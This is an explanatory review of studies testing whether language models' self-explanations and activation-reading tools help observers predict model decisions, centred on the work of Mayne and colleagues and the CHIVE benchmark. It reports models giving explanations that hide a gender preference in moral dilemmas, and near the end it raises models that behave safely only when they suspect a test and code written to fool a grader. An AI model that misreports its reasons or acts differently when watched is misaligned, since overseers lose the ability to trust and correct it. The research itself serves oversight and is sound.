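Observers can get language models to explain their answers in fluent prose with almost no effort. If these self-explanations were reliable, observers would have much less need for slower methods. However, prediction tests have given conflicting results. Explanations from every target model helped observers in the largest test, but they helped none of the observers in another test, which used behaviour that investigators had picked out as surprising.

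### Eighteen models and seven kinds of decision

Mayne and colleagues ran the largest test, with 18 target models from five families: Qwen 3 from Alibaba, Gemma 3 and Gemini 3 from Google, GPT-5 from OpenAI and Claude 4.5 from Anthropic. They wanted a measure that would still work on the newest models. The older cue test plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model's explanation mentions that the hint changed its answer. Such hints rarely change the newest models' answers, which leaves little to measure.

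The questions came from seven public datasets. Three were about patients with possible heart disease, diabetes or a recurrence of breast cancer. Another three were about employees who might leave their jobs, people's incomes and the results of a bank's marketing campaign. The seventh contained moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups.

In the employee dataset, the target model might read about a married woman aged 30 or under who earns less than $3,000 a month in an entry-level research job. It had to predict whether she would leave soon and explain its answer. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the record of another employee who differed in one or two respects, and predicted the target model's answer first without the explanation and then with it. Each dataset supplied 1,000 such pairs of records.

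The table shows seven of the 18 models. The normalised gain is the net share of the observers' errors that explanations removed. The last column shows how often all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Target model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | All observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
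| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Every model's explanations helped observers predict its decisions, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% after normalising. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily explain itself better. The gain rose with size among the Qwen models but not among the commercial ones. Letting a model reason for longer made a small difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none for GPT-5.2.

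The normalised gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. Those from Gemma 3 12B increased the observers' errors by 30%. Mayne and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in too many ways to say why the gain varied.

Explanations also became less useful as the second record differed more from the first. The normalised gain for Qwen3-32B fell when the limit on differing features rose from one to three, and fell again when it rose to five. An explanation of one decision seems to apply only to very similar cases.

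### When every observer is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened with about 6% to 15% of explanations, most often with the smallest models.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. The explanation did not mention gender, so an observer who believed it would expect the same choice with the sexes reversed. But when four women stood ahead and four men to the side, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

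Such cases, where a model conceals a preference about people, were not typical. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were no more common when the two records differed in sex, race or age, but were about one and a half times as common when they differed in education. In the breast-cancer dataset, a difference in radiotherapy nearly doubled the rate. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter to the task. Their tests gave the models no clear incentive to hide anything, so the result may not hold for a model that has one.

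The rates are also an upper limit on the harm that explanations did, because they count every case in which all five observers were wrong with the explanation, even if all five would have been wrong without it. Language models often make the same mistakes as one another, and all five will sometimes mispredict a target model that answers partly at random.

### Reasoning, rationales and quoted evidence

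In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth of the University of Vienna, language-model observers gained more on the general-knowledge questions. The weaker observer gained about 30 points and the stronger one about 15. It made little difference whether the target model had reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

The way Hong and Roth wrote the follow-up questions mattered more. Replacing a key term with a related one usually produced the largest gains for the weaker observer. For the stronger observer, changing a quantity, such as "all birds" to "some birds", produced some of the largest gains. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different follow-up questions.

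These gains are also weak evidence about human readers. On the questions that people also answered, a language-model observer's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, and the people gained only 2 points.

Hong and Roth's second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-explanations with feature attributions expressed in words. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

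| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in smoother prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

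Chain of thought helped the observer predict the model's answers far more than the other explanations did, and a plain quotation helped more than the models' own justifications. But the prompts that Hong and Roth print don't include the passage. If the observer never saw it, an explanation could help just by revealing part of it. In one case, the explanation gave the observer as much information about the passage as about the model. The observer had to predict the answer to "When was the Office of Eastern Medicine founded?" and guessed 1890 without an explanation. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage did not mention such an office, it correctly switched to "not answerable".

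In a further experiment, Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate each target model, and this imitator did see the passage when it answered new questions. Training it on the quoted sentences as well changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Training it on chains of thought raised its accuracy by 15.3 points when it imitated Llama and by 3.3 when it imitated Mistral. Learning from explanations differs from reading them, but these results suggest that the quotations helped mainly by supplying missing text, and that chains of thought contained something more.

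Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations to the user helped observers more than their chains of thought did. But the two studies used "chain of thought" for very different things. Hong and Roth's chains of thought averaged about 33 words, while those of the Qwen 3 models averaged 722, compared with 135 for the explanations. An observer may struggle to find the deciding reason in such a long chain of thought.

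### Would another model's explanation do as well?

An explanation might help an observer because it describes how the target model decides, or because any sensible discussion of the case helps. To find out which, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family and excluded observers related to the model that wrote the explanation. The table gives the normalised gains, with differences calculated before rounding.

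| Target family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped observers predict its decisions better than a substitute did, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently she had joined, while Claude's cited a combination of her low salary, junior position, age and education. When her record was altered to show more education and a longer time at the company, the two models' predictions differed. All five observers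 predicted the target model's answer correctly after reading its own explanation and incorrectly after reading the other model's.

But the advantage is small. Another model's explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain that the target model's own explanations did. Observers were wrong about 28% of the time without explanations, so the difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in normalised gain equals between half a point and just over one point of accuracy.

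The chains of thought in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* followed the same pattern. Llama's own reasoning raised the observer's accuracy by 24.0 points, and reasoning from the other two models raised it by an average of 20.9. For all three target models, other models' reasoning provided roughly 87% to 94% of the benefit of the target's own. In both studies, then, another competent model could have supplied most of the information that helped observers.

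### No help with surprising behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit with more difficult material. They asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain unusual things they had done in response to open-ended prompts. Five observers, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether particular edits to the prompt would change the behaviour. When the models had no special training, their explanations gave none of the five observers any improvement over reading the transcript.

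The choice of target model does not explain the disagreement. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and in Mayne and colleagues' study its explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.2% to 80.3%. Karvonen and colleagues ran it without a separate reasoning stage, but the Gemma 3 models don't have one either, and most of their explanations helped as much as other models' did. The studies' designs also differ in several other ways.

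| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A short record with a fixed list of features | Mostly users' real conversations with a chatbot |
| Cases | Ordinary records | Behaviour that an investigating model had rated unexpected |
| Alteration | Usually one or two features | An edit designed to test a possible cause |
| Prediction | The model's answer to a two-way choice | Whether the behaviour would become much more or less common |
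| Baseline | The record and the model's answer | The whole transcript |

Observer strength is an unlikely explanation. Strong observers usually gain less because they already predict well, but here the weakest gained nothing either.

How much explanations help probably depends on the task. A patient's record contains only a few features, so an explanation that names the important ones is likely to cover whichever one changes. A long conversation can be edited in many ways, and Karvonen and colleagues note that explanations often don't address the particular edit. Even in the simpler format, the benefit can almost disappear, as it did with the moral dilemmas.

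The gain from an explanation also depends on what the observer sees without it. The answer to a question about a patient is a single word, so the explanation is the first reasoning the observer sees, but a full reply in a conversation may already contain the same reasons. Karvonen and colleagues also used similar numbers of true and false claims, so an explanation that only made observers less likely to predict change would do little to improve their accuracy. On the patient records, that effect could account for part of the gain.

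The most important difference may be that Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for cases where the target model behaved surprisingly. If nine-tenths of an explanation's value comes from what any competent model would write, the explanation should help when the target model behaves sensibly and fail when it does not. The false claims in their study also came from hypotheses that an investigator had thought worth testing, so a plausible explanation could support a false claim as easily as a true one.

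In a separate run, the investigators asked Qwen3-8B to reason before answering, then choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the programme had been a big hit. But when the investigators moved the programme from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it only 4 times in 30. Anyone might have offered popularity as the reason, and an observer who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the model would keep choosing the programme after the move.

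Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. A direct test would give observers self-explanations of both ordinary and surprising behaviour from the same conversations, with the full transcript as the baseline for both.

### Do models have private knowledge of themselves?

Mayne and colleagues attribute the small advantage of self-explanations to privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use but an outsider cannot get from its inputs and outputs. Models that reason before answering may instead have repeated reasons they had already written down. But the Gemma 3 models wrote no such reasoning and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

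In an online summary of their paper, Mayne and colleagues also suggest a simpler possibility, that a model may have learned facts about itself during training. It could then report that it gives weight to how long people have been in a job without examining the decision in question, much as a person can say that they are usually late. The swapping test cannot distinguish this kind of learned knowledge from an examination of the decision itself. The test also put the outside model at a disadvantage, because that model was explaining its own matching answer and had seen none of the target's decisions. A fairer comparison would use an outside model that had studied thousands of them.

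Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of another model trained on that behaviour. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a number it would give was even or what the second character of its reply would be. They then trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's.

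In a second experiment, a model received further training that changed its behaviour, but it was not told about the change. Its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about how it used to behave.

But these are predictions of outputs, not explanations of them. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its answer internally and then report the requested property of that answer. A model that did this could predict its answer without being able to explain it. Before training, the models predicted their own outputs no better than always guessing the most common response would. Even after training, they did poorly at predicting longer outputs such as stories.

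Later papers cite this work for opposite conclusions because they refer to different experiments in it. Mayne and colleagues cite the main result, which favours privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test with hints planted in the prompt, in which Binder and colleagues found no such advantage. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to the main result, pointing out that if two models differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, one may predict itself better for that reason alone.

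In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what Llama-3.1-8B's internal features respond to, predict the effect of altering its activations, and predict whether its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. They report that Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than the other models explained it on all three tasks.

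Their detailed results for the first task suggest that much of the advantage may come from reading activations in a familiar format. On descriptions of new features, scored out of 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 when explaining its own features, while two closely related models scored 77.0 and 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B only 63.9. The explainers received the target's activations directly, but models of a different size or family needed a step to convert them. When Li and colleagues prepared this conversion in advance, the 70B model's score rose to 74.1. Familiarity with the format would be useful to engineers, but it is not what people usually mean by introspection. Li and colleagues also note that training changes the explainer, so it is no longer quite the same model as the one it explains.

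This account does not cover their third task, in which the explainer works from text alone. That task is the most like a prediction test, and the evidence on it conflicts. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about how edits would affect Qwen's behaviour, then repeated this for Llama's behaviour. They report that Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models on prompts containing hints. In their own experiment, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

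Karvonen and colleagues do not regard their negative result as final. The effect may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when the behaviours are so varied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports a negative result, from a different kind of test. Models asked about their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their outputs are, did no better than when asked about another model's.

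Current evidence supports a self-knowledge advantage on some narrow tasks, but not on the varied behaviour that an investigator would most want a model to explain. Investigators also seem to lose little in practice by doing without it. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, the trained models only approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target and read only the transcript.

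## Do tools that read a model's internals help an observer predict it?

When a model explains a decision in text, it may leave out whatever produced the decision. Activations are part of the computation that produced it, so an observer who could read them might learn something that neither the transcript nor the model's explanation contains. By 2023, researchers were already scoring such readings by how well they predicted the activity of single neurons, though not the model's decisions.

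### Scoring descriptions of neurons

A neuron is one of the small units whose outputs make up a network's activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe what each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, responds to. They scored each description in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text marked with the neuron's activation on each word, and writes a short description such as "days of the week".
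2. GPT-4 uses the description to estimate how strongly the neuron activates on each word of ten passages.
3. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations, so a perfect match scores 1.

OpenAI's summary of the work reports that more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly.

Even the high scores were misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sampled 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on new sentences. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the words that fitted its description, and the description covered only 50% of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron described as activating on days of the week activated on sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

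Such descriptions could score well because of how the passages were chosen. Five of the ten were those that activated the neuron most strongly, and the other five were random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about one of the two years, but the score falls only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is about 0.5%.

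Even a perfect description of when a neuron activates would not be enough to predict a model's decision, because neurons that fit the same description can affect the output differently. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model keep count of sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 identify the ones that affect its output, by changing the neurons' values. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they take for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen on the basis of their descriptions affected the output no more than randomly chosen ones. A neuron can contain information without the model using it there, so an observer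 also needs to know what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

### Three tools for reading activations

Newer tools describe the activations at a point in the text together, instead of one neuron at a time. Sparse autoencoders do this by listing the active features. Each feature has a label, usually written by a language model in much the same way as the neuron descriptions.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The user selects a passage and might ask what text the other model predicts will come next. Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, for example about an instruction in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this keeps the training material narrow, so the oracle has to generalise to the questions an investigator wants to ask.

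Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder, needs no known answers. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a written description, and the other uses only that description to produce a reconstruction ĥ of the original numbers. Training reduces the difference between the two:

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

variance explained = 1 − error ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A tool that always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

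This procedure does not directly reward true descriptions, and some descriptions contain invented details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for general themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring words.

### How CHIVE finds behaviour to predict

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a test of whether these three tools help an observer predict decisions. To get enough material, they built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that finds surprising behaviour and edits prompts to discover its causes. The misread randomNum function was one of its finds. CHIVE works in four steps:

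1. **Sample.** The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most prompts come from people's real conversations with a chatbot. Gemma misstated the function's range in 26 of its 30 answers.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and rates how unexpected the behaviour is on a scale of 1 to 5. Behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of answers go forward. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, in this case whether an answer puts the top of the range at about max. Another model applies the same question to every later answer, so that the rates are comparable.
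3. **Investigate.** An Opus agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how the rate changes. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Investigations with an average of at least 8 over five ratings are kept.

The table shows what the agent found out about randomNum.

| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
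|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename both, to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename both, to upper and lower | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 43% |

The agent concluded that the two names together create an expectation about the range that overrides Gemma's arithmetic. The first eight rows support this well. Names that suggest limits produce more errors than neutral names, and the rest of the script makes no difference.

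The last row is harder to explain. The agent considered whether Gemma noticed the problem but avoided pointing out a bug. It recorded this idea as refuted because errors persisted when the prompt included a request to report bugs, even though that request halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they score observers only on the measured results of the edits.

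### Turning experiments into a test

Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Results in between, such as the 44-point fall after the request for bugs, are left out. The wide gap is sensible because the difference between two rates, each based on 30 answers, can have a 95% margin of error of about 25 points.

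Language-model judges then removed three kinds of claim. The first kind gave a vague cause, such as the claim that a combination of story elements makes a model pick a certain name for a character. The second kind did not hold when an agent made the same edit in its own way. The third kind involved edits that changed several things at once.

| Stage | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 1,408 | 1,320 |
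| Claims | 4,433 | 4,041 |
| After removing vague causes and balancing true and false | 1,637 | 1,870 |
| After removing claims that failed to reproduce | 1,433 | 1,666 |
| After removing edits with several changes | 1,294 | 1,497 |

The filters leave behaviour with a fairly clear cause, which should be the easiest kind to explain. If a tool fails here, the reason is not that the behaviour was too chaotic to explain. But the remaining claims are less typical of what models do, so Karvonen and colleagues also ran the test on all 4,433 claims about Gemma.

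### No tool beat the transcript

The observer read the transcript and a claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions, it could consult one tool up to five times. With the oracle, it chose a passage and asked a question. With the other two tools, it chose up to 32 positions in the text. One tool returned a description of each position, and the other returned the 15 most active features with their labels.

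The table gives AUROC for the claims about Gemma, on which guessing would score 0.5.

| What the observer had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

All nine scores with a tool are lower than the matching score without one. The differences are tiny for Opus and GPT-5.5. Gemini did significantly worse with either autoencoder, and the natural language autoencoder reduced its advantage over guessing by almost half.

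Accuracy shows the same pattern. With only the transcript, Opus was right about 73% of the claims. The next table shows how many percentage points its accuracy changed with each tool, calculated from the share of its answers that the tool reversed.

| Tool | On true claims | On false claims | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | −4 | +2 | −1 |
| Natural language autoencoder | −10 | +7 | −2 |
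| Sparse autoencoder | −7 | +3 | −2 |

The overall losses are small enough that chance could explain most of them. But the changes on true and false claims show that Opus used the tools. They changed its answer on 8% to 16% of claims, and the other two tools, like the natural language autoencoder, made it more likely to predict no effect.

With Qwen3-8B as the target and Opus as the observer, again no tool improved on the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result by varying the number of tool calls and text positions, rewriting the instructions by hand, and having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings. They also gave the observer the autoencoder's description of every word in short transcripts, and used all the claims without filtering them. None of these changes helped, and the tools also made no improvement when Qwen reasoned before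 answering, even on the claims the observer was least sure about.

### The missing link between cause and behaviour

Each claim links a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' outputs almost always described both, but an observer could usually see both in the transcript already. The observer needed to know whether the feature caused the behaviour. For 479 true claims, a language-model judge checked whether the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link, and found that they did for only three (0.6%). Descriptions of every word in the transcripts raised the figure only to 1.2%, so the low rate was not just a result of where the observer had looked.

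The descriptions sometimes helped. For the animation script, one read "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed the observer to the parameter names. More often, the observer had to draw conclusions from what the descriptions left out, and two cases show why that is risky.

In the first, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The observer had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stated that the chatbot must reply in natural language. No description mentioned that MiniLM cannot generate text, so the observer lowered its probability of a change from 50% to 25%, and Gemma did keep its recommendation.

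In the second example, Gemma had to write a script introduction for a headline about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected", and it invented a story about secret charity. The observer had to estimate the probability that the charity story would disappear if "crew" were changed to "fans". The description at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the observer lowered its estimate from 34% to 20%. This time it was wrong to do so, because the word "crew" had prompted the charity story.

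Descriptions can also point to the wrong cause. A user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up one called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. The observer concluded that changing the default would probably make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

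A reader of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post announcing the results, asked whether the tools more often missed the right cause or suggested a wrong one. The reversed answers can't settle this because both failures can lead an observer to predict "no effect", as they did with the crew and with xqc. The same reader suggested that many of the behaviours may be simple habits from the training data that involve little processing for any tool to detect.

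Despite these failures, the descriptions can carry some information about the conversation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared real descriptions with shuffled ones taken from other conversations. On one set of tests, a language model judging from the descriptions did 12% better with real ones from a Qwen model's autoencoder, and 26% better with Gemma's. With an activation oracle's descriptions, the gain was 19% or 8%, depending on which layer of the network the oracle read, but on another comparison the judge did slightly worse with the real descriptions than with shuffled ones. The observers in CHIVE needed descriptions that added information to the transcript, and a gain over shuffled text shows only that a description is related to its conversation.

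### Would it help to intervene?

Observers in CHIVE could read the target model's activations but not change them. In practice, an investigator might do both. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to study how Claude Opus 4.6 completes a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot. The autoencoder's description of the activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. They edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme, mostly to "mouse" or "house". This is much better evidence than the description alone that what the description refers to affects the rhyme.

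Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because the correct answers in their test come from an intervention. An observer who could edit the prompt would run the same experiment, and one who could edit activations could run something close to it. The rule is well justified, but it means the test measures only part of what the tools can do.

Interventions can reveal influences that a transcript does not show. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) had two models judge whether the writer of a personal story was at fault. When the prompt suggested that the writer was at fault, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model. A manual search of 500 responses from each model found only 113 acknowledgements of the suggestion by DeepSeek and four by Gemma.

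To trace the influence, the researchers kept a response fixed and compared the model's probabilities for each next word with and without the suggestion. They trained a small module to edit the activations to turn one set of probabilities into the other, then looked at which edits mattered most. Many were at the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than at words that carried the reasoning. The researchers then copied the original model's activations at these places from one run to the other and confirmed that these activations carried a substantial part of the effect.

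But this method starts with both versions of the prompt, so the investigator already knows what the edit does. The method can trace an influence through the model but can't predict whether an edit will have one.

One of its results may help explain CHIVE's. For the DeepSeek model, a module trained to match output probabilities recovered 47.8% of the suggestion's effect on those probabilities, while one trained to reconstruct activations recovered 20.4%. For Gemma, reconstruction could even make the match worse. Both kinds of autoencoder in CHIVE learn by reconstructing activations, so they may capture most of an activation and still miss the part that determines the decision. However, Im and colleagues did not test those autoencoders.

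### Would weights or circuits help?

Activations record what a model computed on one input. How it would respond to a different input also depends on its weights, the fixed numbers that turn one set of activations into the next. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their tools may have failed for this reason. The causal link may also be present in the activations, and better tools, or better ways of using them, might find it.

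An earlier study with artificial models suggests that the type of information matters more than access to circuits itself. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An observer saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and predicted the rest. The table shows the observer's accuracy.

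| What the observer had besides ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

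Each figure has a 90% margin of error of about 2 points. Circuit tracing, which maps the internal steps that lead to an output, gave no reliable benefit. The two methods that helped, gradients and relevance patching, both estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision. A gradient measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea.

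Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but 2% or less in the scores based on sparse autoencoders. Scores from several of the unhelpful tools mostly depended on which fact was being scored. This resembles the problem in CHIVE, where the outputs described what was in the text without showing what mattered.

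The models were tiny by current standards, and their rules were far neater than the causes of most real behaviour. Gradients might also break CHIVE's ban on interventions, since they estimate the effect of changing the input. Even so, the result gives developers of new tools something specific to try.

### How much room was there to improve?

The best possible score on CHIVE is unknown, so an observer with only the transcript might already have scored close to it, which would have left the tools no chance to help.

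That seems unlikely. Karvonen and colleagues found that models trained on such claims scored slightly higher than Opus on the unfiltered set, by 0.015 for Qwen3-8B and 0.033 for a much larger Qwen model. Opus had therefore missed some predictable cases, but these results don't show how many more there were.

The information in a tool's output also sets a limit. Zhong and colleagues prove that for an ideal observer

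gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

where I is the information that the output provides about the decision beyond everything the observer already has. If I is 0.02 (in natural units), no observer can gain more than 10 percentage points. If the output only repeats the transcript, I is zero, so it can help only an observer who had overlooked something, and in CHIVE that evidently did not happen often enough to matter.

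### Are the tools better at suggesting hypotheses?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their autoencoder mainly as a source of hypotheses, which investigators can check by other means. For instance, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the investigators to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. On this view, CHIVE tests the wrong skill, because the observer is given a hypothesis and only has to judge whether it is true.

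Karvonen and colleagues replied with a small experiment on four published case studies. They described each behaviour to two Claude models released before the case studies and asked each model for its five best guesses at the cause. The table shows how many times out of ten the published cause came first or among the first three.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first | Opus 4.1: top three | Opus 4.5: first | Opus 4.5: top three |
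|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plans a rhyme in advance | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Keeps returning to a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The models needed no access to activations to make these guesses. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a strong model can nearly always guess roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 attempts, so the harder task, and the one CHIVE tests, is working out which guess is correct.

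Four cases are too few to establish such a general claim, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have included clues. A tool that lists guesses is also less useful than one that immediately points to the right guess. But pointing to the right guess requires choosing among hypotheses as well as generating them, and CHIVE found no sign that the tools help with that choice.

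The argument is weaker for other uses of these tools. A tool could scan thousands of transcripts for unusual activations and find behaviour that nobody had noticed, and so could not have asked the model to explain. It could also reveal a quirk that developers deliberately trained into a model. These tools have done well at that task because the quirk leaves traces unrelated to the prompt.

### Questions that no experiment can easily answer

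Samuel Marks, one of the researchers behind CHIVE, commented on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* that the test of these tools was fair and that the result had lowered his opinion of them. But he had expected the tools to be most useful in two other situations. In the first, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it classifies the scenario as a likely test. Investigators could check this by making the scenario more realistic, but it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill somebody. In the second, a model might give answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice, even though its activations contain information about those flaws.

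The behaviour in CHIVE, mostly coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, is also simpler than much of what worries developers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated misbehaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation inside the model.

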